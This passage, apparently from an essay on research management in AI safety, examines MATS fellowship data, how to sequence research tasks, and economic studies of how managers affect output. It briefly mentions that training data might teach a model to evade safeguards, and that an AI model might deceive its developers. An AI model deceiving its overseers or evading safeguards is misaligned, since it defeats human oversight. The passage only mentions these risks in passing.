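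An example from Shah's interview shows why someone needs the authority to reverse a decision. Two or three years earlier, many people wanted companies to add alignment research to models' training text so that the models could later help with that research. Shah says opinion has since nearly reversed, because the text might teach a model to imitate a malicious AI or show it how to evade safeguards. He uses this to argue that companies shouldn't commit to specific safety measures years ahead. A research organisation that promises its funders three years of work on one method has a similar problem.

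### Does discretion narrow the field's bets?

One objection to giving managers more of these decisions is that the field's direction would depend on a few people's tastes. A programme manager who dislikes theory could deprive theorists of new colleagues for years. Since nobody has shown that anyone can judge agendas very accurately, it may be safer to spread the choice across many people.

ARPA-E's experience suggests the opposite, at least when the alternative is a panel. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal scores of 5, 5 and 1, and another 4, 4 and 4. The averages are 3.7 and 4, so a panel that ranks by average will fund the second proposal, even though no reviewer scored it above 4. A single director could fund the first. A funder that averaged the ratings from the 2025 expert survey would tend to favour monitoring, which already has broad support, over areas on which the experts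 disagreed.

Defenders of strong managers also reply that someone always makes the choice. Without a mentor-selection manager, MATS's committee and leaders would still choose mentors, perhaps with less evidence and more weight on reputation. This is correct, but it doesn't settle how many people should choose. Ten directors with different tastes will support a wider range of agendas than a committee that averages ten opinions, and one director with the whole budget may support a narrower range than either.

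The danger of letting one person choose research directions depends on how much of the field that person controls. With about 300 fellows a year, MATS accounts for 12% to 15% of the people expected to train in research fellowships in 2026. A bad allocation there would be harmful, but other programmes could make up for some of it unless they consult the same advisers and compete for the same mentors. ARPA-E has further protections that AI safety organisations could copy at little expense. It hires programme directors for renewable three-year terms, expects colleagues to criticise their plans, and encourages each director to fund several technical approaches to the same target.

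### Which roles carry agenda value

The people whose judgement about agendas matters most are founders, research leads, heads of company safety teams, and programme directors at funders, most of whom don't think of themselves as managers. A mentor-selection manager also belongs on this list, having less authority but a wide reach. If that manager's advice raised the average value of 300 fellows' agendas by 2%, the gain would equal the work of six extra fellows. A research manager with 15 fellows would have to raise their output by 40% to match it. The 2% is invented, and it would have to be a gain over what the committee and MATS's leaders would have chosen without the manager. Some mentors whom MATS turned down would also pursue their agendas anyway, with other staff.

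Managers one step above a safety team, such as Dragan, can have as much influence as the team's head over what a company does with the research. Programme managers who run admissions affect agendas more slowly and less deliberately.

Most research managers can realistically contribute by helping to scope projects and decide when to stop them. They can ask who will use a result, insist on a simple baseline, and be the first to say that a project isn't working. Someone applying for a management job because some research agendas are much more valuable than others should ask the employer who decides which projects to drop, and when a manager last changed that person's mind.

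## How management raises research output

A manager with no say over a team's research agenda can still help the team get more done. In the model, the manager can raise g, the extra output from each researcher, or h, the extra researchers the team can take on. Most of the AI safety data on g and h come from surveys of MATS fellows and their mentors, while the studies with stronger designs look at other kinds of work.

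MATS adopted its current form of research management in late 2023. Until then it had offered fellows optional coaching on planning, productivity and careers. The coaches rarely met mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor might see different coaches, which made it hard to spot problems they had in common. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative that London staff tried with Ethan Perez's fellows. Each fellow had a compulsory weekly check-in with the same manager, who asked about progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for Perez. The manager then sent Perez a weekly summary. Perez said these summaries gave him "almost all of the value" of his own one-to-one check-ins, and MATS adopted the approach for most of its next cohort.

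### Setting goals

A research manager's basic tool is a weekly meeting of about 30 minutes. The London manager whose account appears earlier uses it to ask about progress and wellbeing, discuss the latest results, and agree goals for the next week. Follow-up work, such as reading drafts and sorting out logistics, takes roughly another hour per fellow. The manager says this doesn't always require deep technical understanding; it is often enough to ask what matters most in the project and what the fellow is unsure about.

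Without these meetings, a project tends to drift. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, which covers the four months when many fellows continue their projects after the main programme, reports that fellows tend to concentrate on hands-on tasks and that many would benefit from setting milestones. A week spent on a side issue is 8% of a twelve-week project. The fellow may not notice because the work still feels productive, and a mentor who sees only that week's results may miss it too. One mentor in the winter programme said that fellows with a research manager sometimes arrived with a sensible plan for the rest of the programme and were very aware of the deadlines.

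### Choosing what to try first

Once the goals are set, the researcher has to decide which part of the project to do first. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, argues in his essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* for starting with whatever will reveal failure fastest. That may be neither the easiest part, where many people start because it gives them a sense of progress, nor the hardest, where others start.

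Suppose a project fails if any one of its three parts fails. The researcher has to check that a model shows some bad behaviour, develop a training method that removes it, and build a large dataset to test the method.

| Task | Weeks | Chance of failure | Chance of failure per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the behaviour occurs | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Develop the method | 8 | 60% | 7.5% |
| Build the dataset | 4 | 5% | 1.25% |

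A researcher who starts with the safest task spends four weeks on the dataset, then one on the check if the dataset worked, then eight on the method if the check also worked. The average time before the project either succeeds or fails is

4 + (0.95 × 1) + (0.95 × 0.6 × 8) = 9.5 weeks.

Starting with the riskiest task, the method, takes 9.4 weeks on average, which is hardly better. Starting with the check, then the method, then the dataset takes 6.8 weeks. The project has the same 23% chance of success in any order, but the researcher spends much less time on failures in the third. If the researcher always has a similar project to start next, the third order produces 40% more successes a year than the first.

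The general rule comes from comparing two tasks, A and B, which take a and b weeks and succeed with probabilities p and q. Doing A first takes a + pb weeks on average, and doing B first takes b + qa. A should come first when

(1 − p)/a > (1 − q)/b,

that is, when A has the higher chance of failure per week.

The numbers in the table are invented, and researchers don't know their chances of failure to the nearest 5%. They often don't need to, because the check should come first as long as its chance of failure is above 7.5%, so guesses of 20% and 40% lead to the same decision. A more serious limitation is that a quick test can give the wrong answer. A researcher who runs the check carelessly and misses the behaviour will abandon the project for no good reason. Steinhardt also recommends looking for quick ways to test each part of a project before doing any of it properly, which can reveal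 a problem with the method in less than eight weeks.

A manager can apply all this without any opinion on whether the method will work, by asking how long each task will take and how likely it is to fail. Good researchers ask themselves the same questions. But the most informative test is also the one most likely to bring bad news, so researchers can easily put it off unless they know somebody will soon ask about it.

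### Finding what is in the way

A researcher who gets stuck the day after a weekly meeting with a mentor may stay stuck for six days. If problems arise at random times, the average wait for the next meeting is three and a half days. A second meeting halfway through the week, with a manager who could solve the same problems, would cut the average wait to less than two days. The real saving is smaller, because a manager can't solve every technical problem and researchers can also message their mentors between meetings. One group of MATS mentors promised to answer within about 48 hours.

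Many of the problems aren't technical, though. In the survey by Drew and colleagues, one fellow said that a manager helped set up cloud computing. Another described being asked repeatedly exactly what was slowing the work down, and realising during these conversations that part of the cause was a near-constant lack of sleep. A mentor with half an hour a week would be unlikely to find that out, and might not consider it their business.

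A manager who follows many projects can also see when one person has already solved another's problem. The extension retrospective describes some new fellows who did not at first know they were extending an earlier fellow's work, a missed opportunity for MATS to introduce them to that fellow at the start.

### Getting more from the mentor

Fellows meet their mentor for 30 minutes a week by default, and that time is easy to waste. One fellow in the winter programme, whose meetings shrank to 20 or 30 minutes near the end, recalled spending most of that time on updates and getting almost no help with the project between meetings.

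Managers try to prevent this by moving the update out of the meeting. They send the mentor a summary beforehand and help the fellow work out which decisions need the mentor's opinion. If the update normally takes 15 of the 30 minutes, this doubles the time available for advice.

Managers also hear about problems that fellows don't raise with their mentors. Mentors help decide whether a fellow gets into the extension phase, and funders may ask for their opinion of the fellow, so fellows have a reason to hide difficulties from them. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after fellows raised the matter with their research manager. Another used the manager's reports to deal with small problems and signs of dissatisfaction at the next meeting, and thought these would otherwise have surfaced much later, if at all.

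A third mentor said that the manager's information helped set the project's direction, but that the fellow and mentor would probably have chosen the same direction without it and "just taken longer". By this account, the manager helped the fellow get more done but didn't change what the fellow worked on.

### Conflict and morale

Research in a new field is often discouraging, and fellows do it far from home, for a few months, among people they have just met. One fellow credited a research manager with resolving major problems between members of a group. Another valued the emotional support, especially for a colleague who was struggling, and a third said talking to a manager had helped them avoid more burnout. MATS also had a community manager for such problems, but two thirds of fellows met that person only once. A research manager who sees someone every week is more likely to notice that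 something is wrong. A former MATS research manager says that learning in half an hour how somebody is doing, including what they aren't saying, is a skill that develops with practice.

It is hard to quantify what a team loses when nobody does this, and in most weeks it loses nothing. But if two collaborators stop speaking to each other in week five of a ten-week project, they can lose most of the project. A manager who prevents one such failure among ten two-person projects therefore raises the group's output by perhaps 5%.

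### Writing it up

The ten-week main programme was seldom long enough for fellows to write up their results, and many said that the extension phase was the only part of MATS in which they produced work that others could read and assess. During the 2024 extension, managers became more involved in projects and concentrated on helping fellows prepare conference papers. About 75% of fellows published a paper, a blog post or code. MATS can't tell how many would have done so without a manager.

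Managers can also save mentors time. One mentor in the winter programme said that the research manager knew how the fellow's reports should be structured, so the mentor could concentrate on the content.

### Supervising more people

A manager can increase the number of researchers as well as how much each one gets done. If a senior researcher has ten hours a week for supervision and each junior researcher needs two, the senior researcher can supervise five people. If a manager takes over one of each junior researcher's two hours, the senior researcher can supervise ten.

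In the model's notation, h is 1 because the team has doubled, and no plausible improvement in individual productivity would come close to that. In the comments on the 2024 MATS report by yams and colleagues, a co-author made a similar estimate. He said that one manager makes room for five to ten more hires, and credited the manager with about half of the team's output, equivalent to two and a half to five employees. He added that this only holds if the organisation couldn't have hired those people without the manager.

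That condition is demanding. The organisation needs money for the manager and five more juniors, and it needs five applicants who are good enough. It must also be unable to hire a second senior researcher, who could supervise five juniors and do some research. Interviews with employers suggest that such people are scarce, so this last requirement is probably often met. Anthropic's interpretability team seems to have been in roughly this position in April 2024. A commenter on the MATS report quoted the team as saying that management capacity was likely to limit its growth and that managers were its most important hire.

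The manager must also be able to do the hour's work well enough that the senior researcher doesn't have to redo it. If each hour of the manager's time saves the senior researcher only half an hour, because the senior researcher still has to read reports and correct misunderstandings, each junior needs an hour and a half of the senior researcher's time. The senior researcher can then supervise six juniors, with an hour left over, so adding the manager gains the team only one junior.

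Quality may suffer too. Ten juniors who each do work worth 20% less still produce as much as eight would have, but if the loss is 50%, the expansion has achieved nothing. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports, from a survey of former fellows, that the mentors who provided less value were generally those who had very little time for their fellows or little experience of mentoring. A manager's time is therefore not a perfect substitute for a mentor's. Handing the manager the reminders, reports and questions about deadlines probably does little harm, but handing over the discussion of whether an experiment was sound could do a lot.

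MATS's own data suggest a much smaller saving than one hour in two. In the winter of 2023–24, mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each fellow, as in the example. But the median mentor reported gaining only four productive hours from research management over the ten weeks, and the mean was 8.9. With about three fellows per mentor, the mean comes to a little under 20 minutes per fellow per week. If all of that time went into supervision, a senior researcher with ten hours a week could supervise nearly six people instead of five.

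In that cohort, the number of fellows was limited by MATS's funding rather than by mentors' time, and most mentors got fewer fellows than they had asked for. When asked what they would give up to take on another fellow, 95% of mentors named progress on their own projects, and only 20% named time with their other fellows. So the immediate benefit of research management was mostly that mentors had more time for their own research. Drew and colleagues expected research management to increase the number of fellows per mentor once the programme had more funding.

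### What MATS has measured

Of the 63 fellows in the winter programme, 56 answered the final survey, and 92% of those had met a research manager at least once. Judging by the totals, about 15 mentors answered the questions about how they themselves had benefited.

| Question | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of recommending research management, out of 10 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Extra work accomplished because of it | median 10%, mean 14% | median 10%, mean 12% |
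| Productive hours gained over ten weeks | median 10, mean 21 | median 4, mean 8.9 |
| Cash grant of equal value | median $1,000, mean $1,711 | median $3,000, mean $5,900 |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. Drew and colleagues call the two questions functionally similar, but ten extra hours over ten 40-hour weeks is a gain of 2.5%, not 10%, and even the mean of 21 hours is only about 5%. Perhaps fellows thought the manager had made their other hours more useful, for example by steering them away from pointless experiments. Perhaps they count only a few hours of each day as productive. Or perhaps people aren't sure how much a weekly meeting has helped them, and answer 10% because it is a round number and seems polite.

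The answers about money are closer to the higher figure. Fellows received $30 an hour, or $12,000 over ten weeks, so the median valuation of $1,000 is about 8% of that and the mean about 14%. The same people answered both questions in the same survey, so the answers about money don't independently confirm the higher figure. The valuations also include benefits such as career advice that may not have increased the fellows' research output.

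A senior research manager at MATS has since quoted a higher average gain, 18% more work done, and calculated that a manager with six fellows would add about as much as one more fellow. He called it plausible, but not obvious, that the numbers can be taken at face value. The result is very sensitive to the size of the gain. With six fellows, the 1/n condition requires about 17%, which 18% just meets. At 14%, the manager adds as much as 0.84 of a fellow, and at the 5% implied by the average number of hours, the manager adds 0.3.

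Counting only fellows, though, leaves out the mentors, whose valuations of research management add up to $88,000. That is nearly as much as the $95,810 from almost four times as many fellows, so including mentors would roughly double the benefit. Mentors' valuations are higher partly because their salaries are higher, and a person who earns more will ask for a larger grant in exchange for the same help. But mentors' time is also the scarcest in the field, so their hours probably should count for more.

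Self-reports have weaknesses here. Fellows had to estimate how much they would have achieved without a manager, an outcome they never observed. They were also rating managers they had met every week and mostly liked, in a survey run by the managers' employer. Fellows who benefited enormously can also pull up the average. For example, one former fellow says that a research manager more than doubled their productivity. However, the survey would not capture benefits that appear later, such as better planning habits.

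Only 7% of fellows thought that, without a manager, their mentor would probably or certainly have provided better support. All the mentors who answered thought they could have provided some of the value the manager did, but 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time. For the other 43%, then, part of the manager's work would have happened anyway, at the expense of the mentor's own work.

None of these surveys has a comparison group. A few fellows never met a research manager and some mentors didn't have one, but these groups were too small to show much, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The best available comparison is with the optional coaching that MATS offered in the summer of 2023. According to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, 49 of 60 fellows used it, for 3.4 hours each on average. They rated it 7.9 out of 10 and reported gaining 22 hours. Research management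 got the same rating and an average reported gain of 21 hours, in a programme that was two weeks longer. The median valuation was higher for research management ($1,000, compared with $750 for coaching), but the mean was lower ($1,711, compared with $3,705).

By the fellows' own estimates, the change that MATS considered a success made little difference to them. It may still have been worthwhile, because almost half of the stated value of the new service went to mentors, whom the old coaches seldom spoke to. But the fellows' estimates are a reason to doubt that a compulsory weekly check-in helps a typical researcher much more than a few hours of coaching when they want it.

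Research management seems to be more valuable when the mentor is less involved. Fellows found it more helpful in the extension phase than in the main programme. MATS attributes this largely to mentors being less engaged and fellows being expected to work more independently. This is plausible, but the retrospective relies on 16 survey responses and 18 later surveys and interviews, and the fellows who stayed for the extension were a selected group.

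### Evidence from other workplaces

Outside AI safety, the evidence that managers affect output is much stronger. Lazear and colleagues found that replacing a bad boss with a good one raised output by about as much as adding one worker to a team of nine. The firm's computers recorded how many tasks each worker completed, and because workers changed bosses often, the researchers could separate a boss's effect from the workers' own ability. If a worker's output rises whenever a particular boss is in charge, and the same happens with that boss's other workers, the boss is probably the cause.

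The firm didn't assign bosses at random, so the estimates would be too high if it gave its best bosses to teams that were about to improve for other reasons. Workers under better bosses were also less likely to leave. Lazear and colleagues conclude that bosses contributed mainly by teaching lasting skills, rather than by making people work harder while they were watched. This is encouraging for research management, which also aims to teach lasting skills, although the workers in this study handled routine transactions.

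*Does Management Matter?*, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013), reports the best-known randomised experiment on management, which took place in textile factories near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at 20 plants, then another four months at 14 of them helping managers adopt better practices. These were mostly simple: recording defects and their causes, tracking stock, maintaining machines on a schedule and holding regular meetings about the results. Productivity in the 14 plants rose by 17% in the first year compared with the other six.

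Twenty plants is a small sample, and they belonged to only 17 firms. The plants were also badly run to begin with, so there was a lot to improve. When some of the same economists returned eight or nine years later, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, though they were still better managed than the comparison plants. An AI safety organisation that hires a manager for a year would probably also lose many of the new habits but keep some of the improvement.

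No study seems to have compared research laboratories that were given a manager with similar laboratories left without one. The closest evidence may be a randomised trial of mentoring for academic economists. Francine Blau and colleagues studied a two-day workshop at which junior women met in small groups with senior economists to discuss their work and careers. The workshop had more applicants than places, so the organisers chose participants by lottery. Five years later, members of the first group to attend had on average three more publications than applicants who lost the lottery, and were 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a top journal.

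Those effects are remarkably large for a two-day workshop, and they come from one small cohort. Like a research manager, the workshop provided feedback on papers, career advice and a new group of contacts, but the advice came from successful researchers. It also helped women in a profession with few senior women, and their colleagues may already have had access to such advice.

There is also evidence that students do worse when they lose good scientific supervision. Fabian Waldinger studied the dismissal of mathematicians from German universities under the Nazis, which removed some departments' best professors and left other departments untouched. When the quality of a department's professors fell by one standard deviation, its doctoral students became about 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertations in a top journal. This supports the worry about quality in the supervision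 example. If a manager lets a senior researcher take on more juniors, but each junior gets less of that researcher's scientific advice, the loss could be considerable.

The evidence from call centres and factories applies to some parts of research more than others. Nobody can count discoveries as a firm counts completed transactions, and a researcher who runs twice as many experiments may learn nothing more. But much of a research project is fairly ordinary work: getting access to computers, running the same test on twelve models, cleaning data, answering emails from collaborators, finishing a draft. Suppose this work takes up 60% of a project, and management makes it 17% faster, as in the textile factories, but does nothing for the rest. The project then takes about 91% as long as before, and output rises by about 10%. That matches what the median MATS fellow reported, although the 60% is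 a guess and the match is probably a coincidence.

### What management costs

Weekly half-hour check-ins take up five hours of a fellow's ten weeks, half of the ten hours that the median fellow reported gaining. The survey doesn't make clear whether fellows had already subtracted this time from their answers.

The manager's time is the larger cost. The London manager spent about an hour and a half per fellow per week, which comes to 15 hours over ten weeks. If fellows' and mentors' estimates are right, the average return is about 24 hours per fellow, which makes the support worthwhile, but the median return is ten hours, less than the manager puts in. A programme might therefore do better to shift some of its managers' time from fellows who are coping well to those who aren't. One fellow in the winter programme, an experienced researcher working alone, said that the sessions had mostly not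 been a good use of time. Some junior fellows in the extension phase, however, were confused about what a research manager was for, and MATS concluded that managers should be more explicit with them so that nobody falls "through the cracks".

A reader of the winter retrospective pointed out that when managers write the progress reports for mentors, fellows don't learn to keep a supervisor informed, which is one of the more important skills in research. The reader suggested that fellows gradually take over the reports. Drew's colleagues at MATS replied that fellows have very little time in the main ten weeks, so it makes sense to spare them the work, but that the idea might suit a later phase. One manager had asked fellows to edit the reports before they went to Perez. Fellows who know that the mentor will read the report may also stop being candid with the manager, which would remove much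 of the reason for having one. MATS managers leave anything sensitive out of the reports.

Compulsory sessions can do more harm than good. According to yams and colleagues, fellows in a MATS cohort that had to attend seminars valued them less, on average, than fellows in the next two cohorts, who could choose. The same happened with a course of readings and discussions. MATS concluded that compulsory activities both compete with research for time and take away fellows' freedom to decide how to use it. In the winter of 2023–24, it enrolled everyone in seven weekly discussions of AI safety strategy unless they opted out. The median fellow attended four, and more than half would have preferred fewer.

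These comparisons exaggerate the harm. When a seminar is optional, people who expect to dislike it stay away, so the average rating rises even if nobody gets more out of it. In the later of the two voluntary cohorts, MATS also offered fewer seminars and kept its best speakers, which would have raised the ratings too. Perez, at least, liked having compulsory check-ins, and a member of staff argued that research management is more valuable than the old coaching because managers approach every fellow instead of waiting for people to bring them problems. Compulsory check-ins may work better than compulsory seminars because they are shorter, at half an hour, and are about the fellow's own project.

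The most serious drawback is that managers may push researchers towards whatever is easiest to finish and publish. After the 2024 extension, MATS considered adding project milestones that coincide with conference deadlines, and decided to keep encouraging fellows to aim for publications. This was reasonable, because more than 60% of fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field by the end of the winter programme, and a deadline is one of the few things that reliably gets a paper written. But conference deadlines also favour projects that can be finished in time. Yams and colleagues warn that judging Connectors by their short-term output does them a disservice, because their ideas often take a long time to lead anywhere.

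In the model, such a manager raises t, the amount of research completed, while lowering v, the value of each piece. A team that completes 20% more papers, each worth 20% less, produces 4% less value in total. Its manager would still look successful by almost any measure an employer is likely to track, including the fellows' own estimates of how much more they accomplished.

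## The skills these roles need

A manager who helps to choose research agendas needs different skills from one who helps researchers finish projects. Choosing agendas takes research taste and knowledge of threat models, which are accounts of how AI could cause serious harm. Someone who doesn't know why an AI model might deceive its developers can't judge whether a method for detecting deception is worth two years' work. Choosing agendas also requires a willingness to stop projects. This is partly a matter of temperament, since most people who can see that a project is failing don't want to tell a colleague who has spent eight months on it.

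Raising throughput takes coaching, planning and delegation, as well as enough technical knowledge to notice that a project is stuck. Suppose two researchers say they have no results this week. One is waiting for a training run that takes four days, and nothing is wrong. The other has rewritten the same data-processing code three times. Telling these situations apart takes much less knowledge than fixing the code, but a manager who can't tell the difference will either pester the first researcher or neglect the second.

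### What employers ask for

Adverts for research managers mostly list skills that help researchers get more done. MATS wants two to five years' experience in some combination of project management, people management, research management, technical research, policy work and mentoring. Its other essential requirements include clear communication, empathy, critical thinking, and the ability to find out what is blocking a researcher and deal with it quickly. Applicants must know the basic ideas about catastrophic risk from AI. Deep familiarity with part of the field and a PhD are desirable but not required, and research taste is not listed.

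These requirements have hardly changed in a year. MATS's 2025 advert, *Research Manager (Berkeley, London)*, had almost the same list, but without the bachelor's degree or equivalent experience that MATS now asks for. The list may have served MATS well, or MATS may simply have reused its old advert.

The 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours lists a broader set of skills, because it covers chief operating officers and chiefs of staff as well as programme and research managers. The list includes strategic thinking and prioritisation, delegation, execution, building systems that still work when the staff doubles, winning colleagues over, and hiring. It also includes a style of reasoning in which people state their arguments in terms of probabilities, show how they reached their conclusions, and stay open to other views. 80,000 Hours explains that AI safety organisations get little feedback on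 whether their work is succeeding, so they have to do more of the analysis themselves.

The review uses "prioritisation" to mean comparing the value of an outcome with its cost and with what else the staff could have done. This is closer to choosing agendas than anything in the MATS advert, but someone can do it without research taste if others estimate the value. Neither list mentions the skill of stopping work that is going badly. Employers may take it for granted, or they may not be looking for someone who would use it on their own projects.

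Adverts don't show how employers weigh these skills against each other. Work tests, in which candidates do a sample of the job, might show more. Several AI safety organisations told interviewers in 2026 that a work test was their main way of choosing operations staff, though the interviewers weren't sure the tests measured the skills the jobs needed. In a good test for a research manager, candidates might read notes from four weekly meetings with a fellow, then say when the project began to drift and what they would ask the fellow next, which would reveal much more than an exercise in planning an event.

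### Whether research managers must be good researchers

80,000 Hours reports that Ryan Kidd thinks they often needn't be, and its later review says they need some knowledge of the research, but less than the researchers have. One MATS research manager goes further, saying the job doesn't require any wish to do research. This manager doesn't enjoy research and thinks people can learn everything the job needs except the desire to help others.

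Studies of universities seem to point the other way. Goodall (2009), in *Highly cited leaders and the performance of research universities*, found that a university's research improves, on average, some years after it appoints an accomplished scholar as president. In *Why it matters who leads research universities* (VoxEU), she suggests that such leaders better understand what the university is for, and extends the idea to other organisations that depend on expert knowledge, including those that do R&D.

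An AI safety manager's job is more like a department head's than a university president's. Goodall, McDowell and Singell (2015), in *Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments*, followed 169 heads of 58 American economics departments between 1995 and 2010. When the incoming head's citations were one standard deviation higher, the department's output in leading journals later rose by half a standard deviation more. The number of papers the head had written made no detectable difference, and extra citations mattered less for heads who already had many.

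Goodall and colleagues warn that their study can't establish cause. They counted heads' citations as of 2012, often years after the head took over, so a head might have gained citations because the department was becoming more prominent. Economics papers also often take several years to appear, so a new head could hardly have affected what the department published in the first year or two, except by recruiting people with papers about to come out. Another possible explanation is that distinguished economists prefer to lead departments that are already improving.

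Even if the effect is real, it may come from hiring. Heads of department recruit academics, and a respected scholar may be better at attracting and recognising good ones. A research manager in a fellowship does much less hiring. Ordinary management also seems to matter in universities. Goodall and colleagues cite a study of 112 British universities by McCormack, Propper and Smith, in which departments with better management practices did better at research and teaching.

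The Peter Principle is the idea, from a satirical 1969 book, that organisations will promote people who excel at their current job without much regard for whether they can manage. Benson, Li and Shue tested this in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), using data on 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms, of whom 1,553 became managers. They judged each manager by their subordinates' sales, adjusted for how well those subordinates sold under other managers.

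*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), a Naked Capitalism summary of a study, reports that workers who sold twice as much as a colleague were about 15% more likely to be promoted in a given month. Among those who became managers, however, those who had sold twice as much as another added 7.5% less to their subordinates' sales.

This doesn't show that sales skill makes someone a worse manager. Mediocre salespeople usually have to show some other strength to win promotion, so those who become managers are unusually promising. The same selection effect could explain why finalists for senior jobs who are stronger in research vision seem weaker in collaboration. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at people who narrowly won promotion because their firm happened to be promoting many people that month. The best sellers among them also made worse managers, which suggests that firms had lowered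 their standards for top sellers.

Benson and colleagues estimate that managers would have been 30% better, by this measure, if firms had chosen them only for their potential as managers. They don't conclude that the firms were mistaken, because the hope of promotion may make everyone sell more. That justification is weaker in AI safety, where most researchers would rather keep doing research. Workers who had shared credit for sales with more colleagues made better managers. For a researcher, the nearest equivalent may be a record of helping other people finish their papers.

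The university studies give some reason to want research leads with a strong scientific record, because leads hire researchers and set direction, but a much weaker reason to demand such a record from research managers. Promoting a team's best researcher to research manager also deprives the team of that person's research. Kidd's view has limits, though, because a MATS research manager who specialises in theory and comments on research direction should be at least a competent researcher.

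### Managers assigned at random

Unlike those studies, *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) assigned managers at random, in a laboratory at the University of Essex. Of the 555 participants, who were mostly graduate students, a third became managers. Each manager led four different teams in turn, with two randomly assigned workers in each.

Each team had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems. Its overall score was the lowest of its three scores, so extra numerical answers didn't raise it if the team had neglected the spatial problems. The manager solved problems too, but also decided who worked on what and could reassign people at any time. The manager saw only the overall score, while each worker saw the score for the type of problem they were working on, so the manager had to ask the workers to find out where the team was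 behind. Managers could earn a bonus if their team did well, but workers received a fixed fee.

Some managers consistently raised their teams' scores above what the members' individual test scores predicted. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised the team's score by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a team from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Without the adjustment for test scores, the figure was 0.28, about the same as the gain from making the two workers one standard deviation more skilled. *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*, an earlier version of the paper, put the impact of good managers at roughly twice that of good workers in its abstract, so the comparison seems to depend on the method.

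Better managers kept closer track of their teams. In 13% of groups, at least one person was still working at the end on problems that couldn't raise the score, compared with about 7% of groups whose manager was one standard deviation above average. Weidmann and colleagues note that managers often got absorbed in their own problems. A research manager who would rather be a researcher could make the same mistake by spending too long on one fellow's interesting experiment. Better managers were also more likely to give people the problems they were best at, and they got more work from people who earned nothing extra for trying harder.

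Weidmann and colleagues compared 13 traits among the 90 managers picked by lottery. Only two predicted success: fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems (a correlation of 0.22), and skill at economic decision-making (0.23), which was tested with a game about allocating resources well while handling a lot of numbers. Age, sex, work experience, personality and skill at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes didn't clearly predict success.

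The evidence for the two traits is weaker than the paper suggests. The text reports both results as significant at the 1% level, but the p-values in the table are 0.04 and 0.03. With 13 unrelated traits, chance alone would produce at least one p-value of 0.04 or lower about 40% of the time. The decision-making test also resembles the manager's task in the experiment. By the formula used earlier for agendas, a correlation of 0.23 means the higher scorer of two candidates would be the better manager 57% of the time. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because four short sessions measure a manager's ability only roughly.

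Before the teams formed, participants rated how much they wanted to be a manager, from 1 to 10. In about half the sessions, the people who most wanted the job got it, and in the rest, managers were chosen by lottery. Teams led by the keenest people scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery (p = 0.09). *How do you identify a good manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2026), the version of the study that the Quarterly Journal of Economics accepted, states without qualification in its abstract that people who choose to manage perform worse.

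The result is too uncertain to show that managers who wanted the job did worse. The margin of error runs from 0.27 worse to 0.02 better, and it should probably be wider, because the calculation treats the four teams each manager led as unrelated. It is safer to conclude that wanting the job was no sign of being good at it. People who wanted to manage tended to be more extraverted and more willing to take risks, and they overestimated their own performance more. Among managers chosen because they wanted the job, those who rated their people skills highest tended to do worst on the test of reading emotions.

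An AI safety organisation that considers only people who volunteer to manage may therefore miss good candidates. But the experiment measured people's desire to be in charge for two hours, which is different from the desire to help others that the MATS manager thinks essential. Someone who dislikes managing also probably won't do it for long.

To test whether the results held outside the laboratory, Weidmann and colleagues gave similar tests to 94 store managers at a South American grocery chain. Managers who scored one standard deviation higher on economic decision-making were 0.19 standard deviations better at raising sales. Fluid intelligence made no clear difference this time. They estimate that a manager one standard deviation better than average raises a store's sales by 25%. This estimate may be too high, because they used sales both to identify the good managers and to measure their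 effect, and the chain didn't assign managers to stores at random.

They also found that people who managed well in the laboratory later won more promotions. The study of sales workers is a reason for caution here, since firms often promote people for something other than managing well.

The experiment tested a narrow part of management. Managers who spend fifteen minutes with strangers have little chance to resolve a conflict or notice that someone is burning out, so the result for reading emotions is only weak evidence against MATS's demand for empathy. The teams could also track their performance through a score on a screen, which research teams don't have.

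### How much context a newcomer needs

An April 2026 comparison of applicants for research and non-research jobs argued that many non-research jobs require a good understanding of AI safety. A commenter who works in operations at a think tank covering dozens of subjects disagreed. They said that a really good manager can learn the essentials of a new field in two or three weeks, and that teaching someone to manage is much harder.

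One author replied that a programme manager at a small organisation makes strategic decisions almost every week, and that people who don't understand the field well tend to make them badly. The author said that gaining this understanding can take months and often doesn't happen at all, but accepted that larger organisations have more specialised jobs that need less context.

They seem to have had different jobs in mind. Another commenter gave the example of managing the development of a training course, where a specialist writes the content and the manager handles the schedule, staff, budget and quality. A capable newcomer could probably do that within weeks. It would take longer to learn to budget for a future in which very powerful AI arrives soon, which 80,000 Hours gives as an example of strategic taste. One expert told the charity they would accept a candidate with several fewer years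 of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on such questions.

The evidence on both sides is anecdotal. In the 2026 interviews, one organisation described hiring a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. The hire learned enough within weeks and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. Another organisation had its operations run by people with no background in the work, and had to train them and correct their mistakes. Interviewees disagreed about research managers. One thought a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research, while another thought seniority mattered more because context takes only weeks to learn.

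Some of what employers call a lack of context may be disagreement. Suppose a new programme manager signs a five-year office lease because they expect AI to develop slowly. To a director who expects the world to change completely within three years, this looks like ignorance, but the manager may know the arguments and find them unconvincing. Employers can also mistake unfamiliarity with the field's vocabulary for indifference to its aims. Agreement matters more at some organisations than at others. 80,000 Hours contrasts the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose detailed worldview affects all its work, with the think tank CSET, which has less of a house view.

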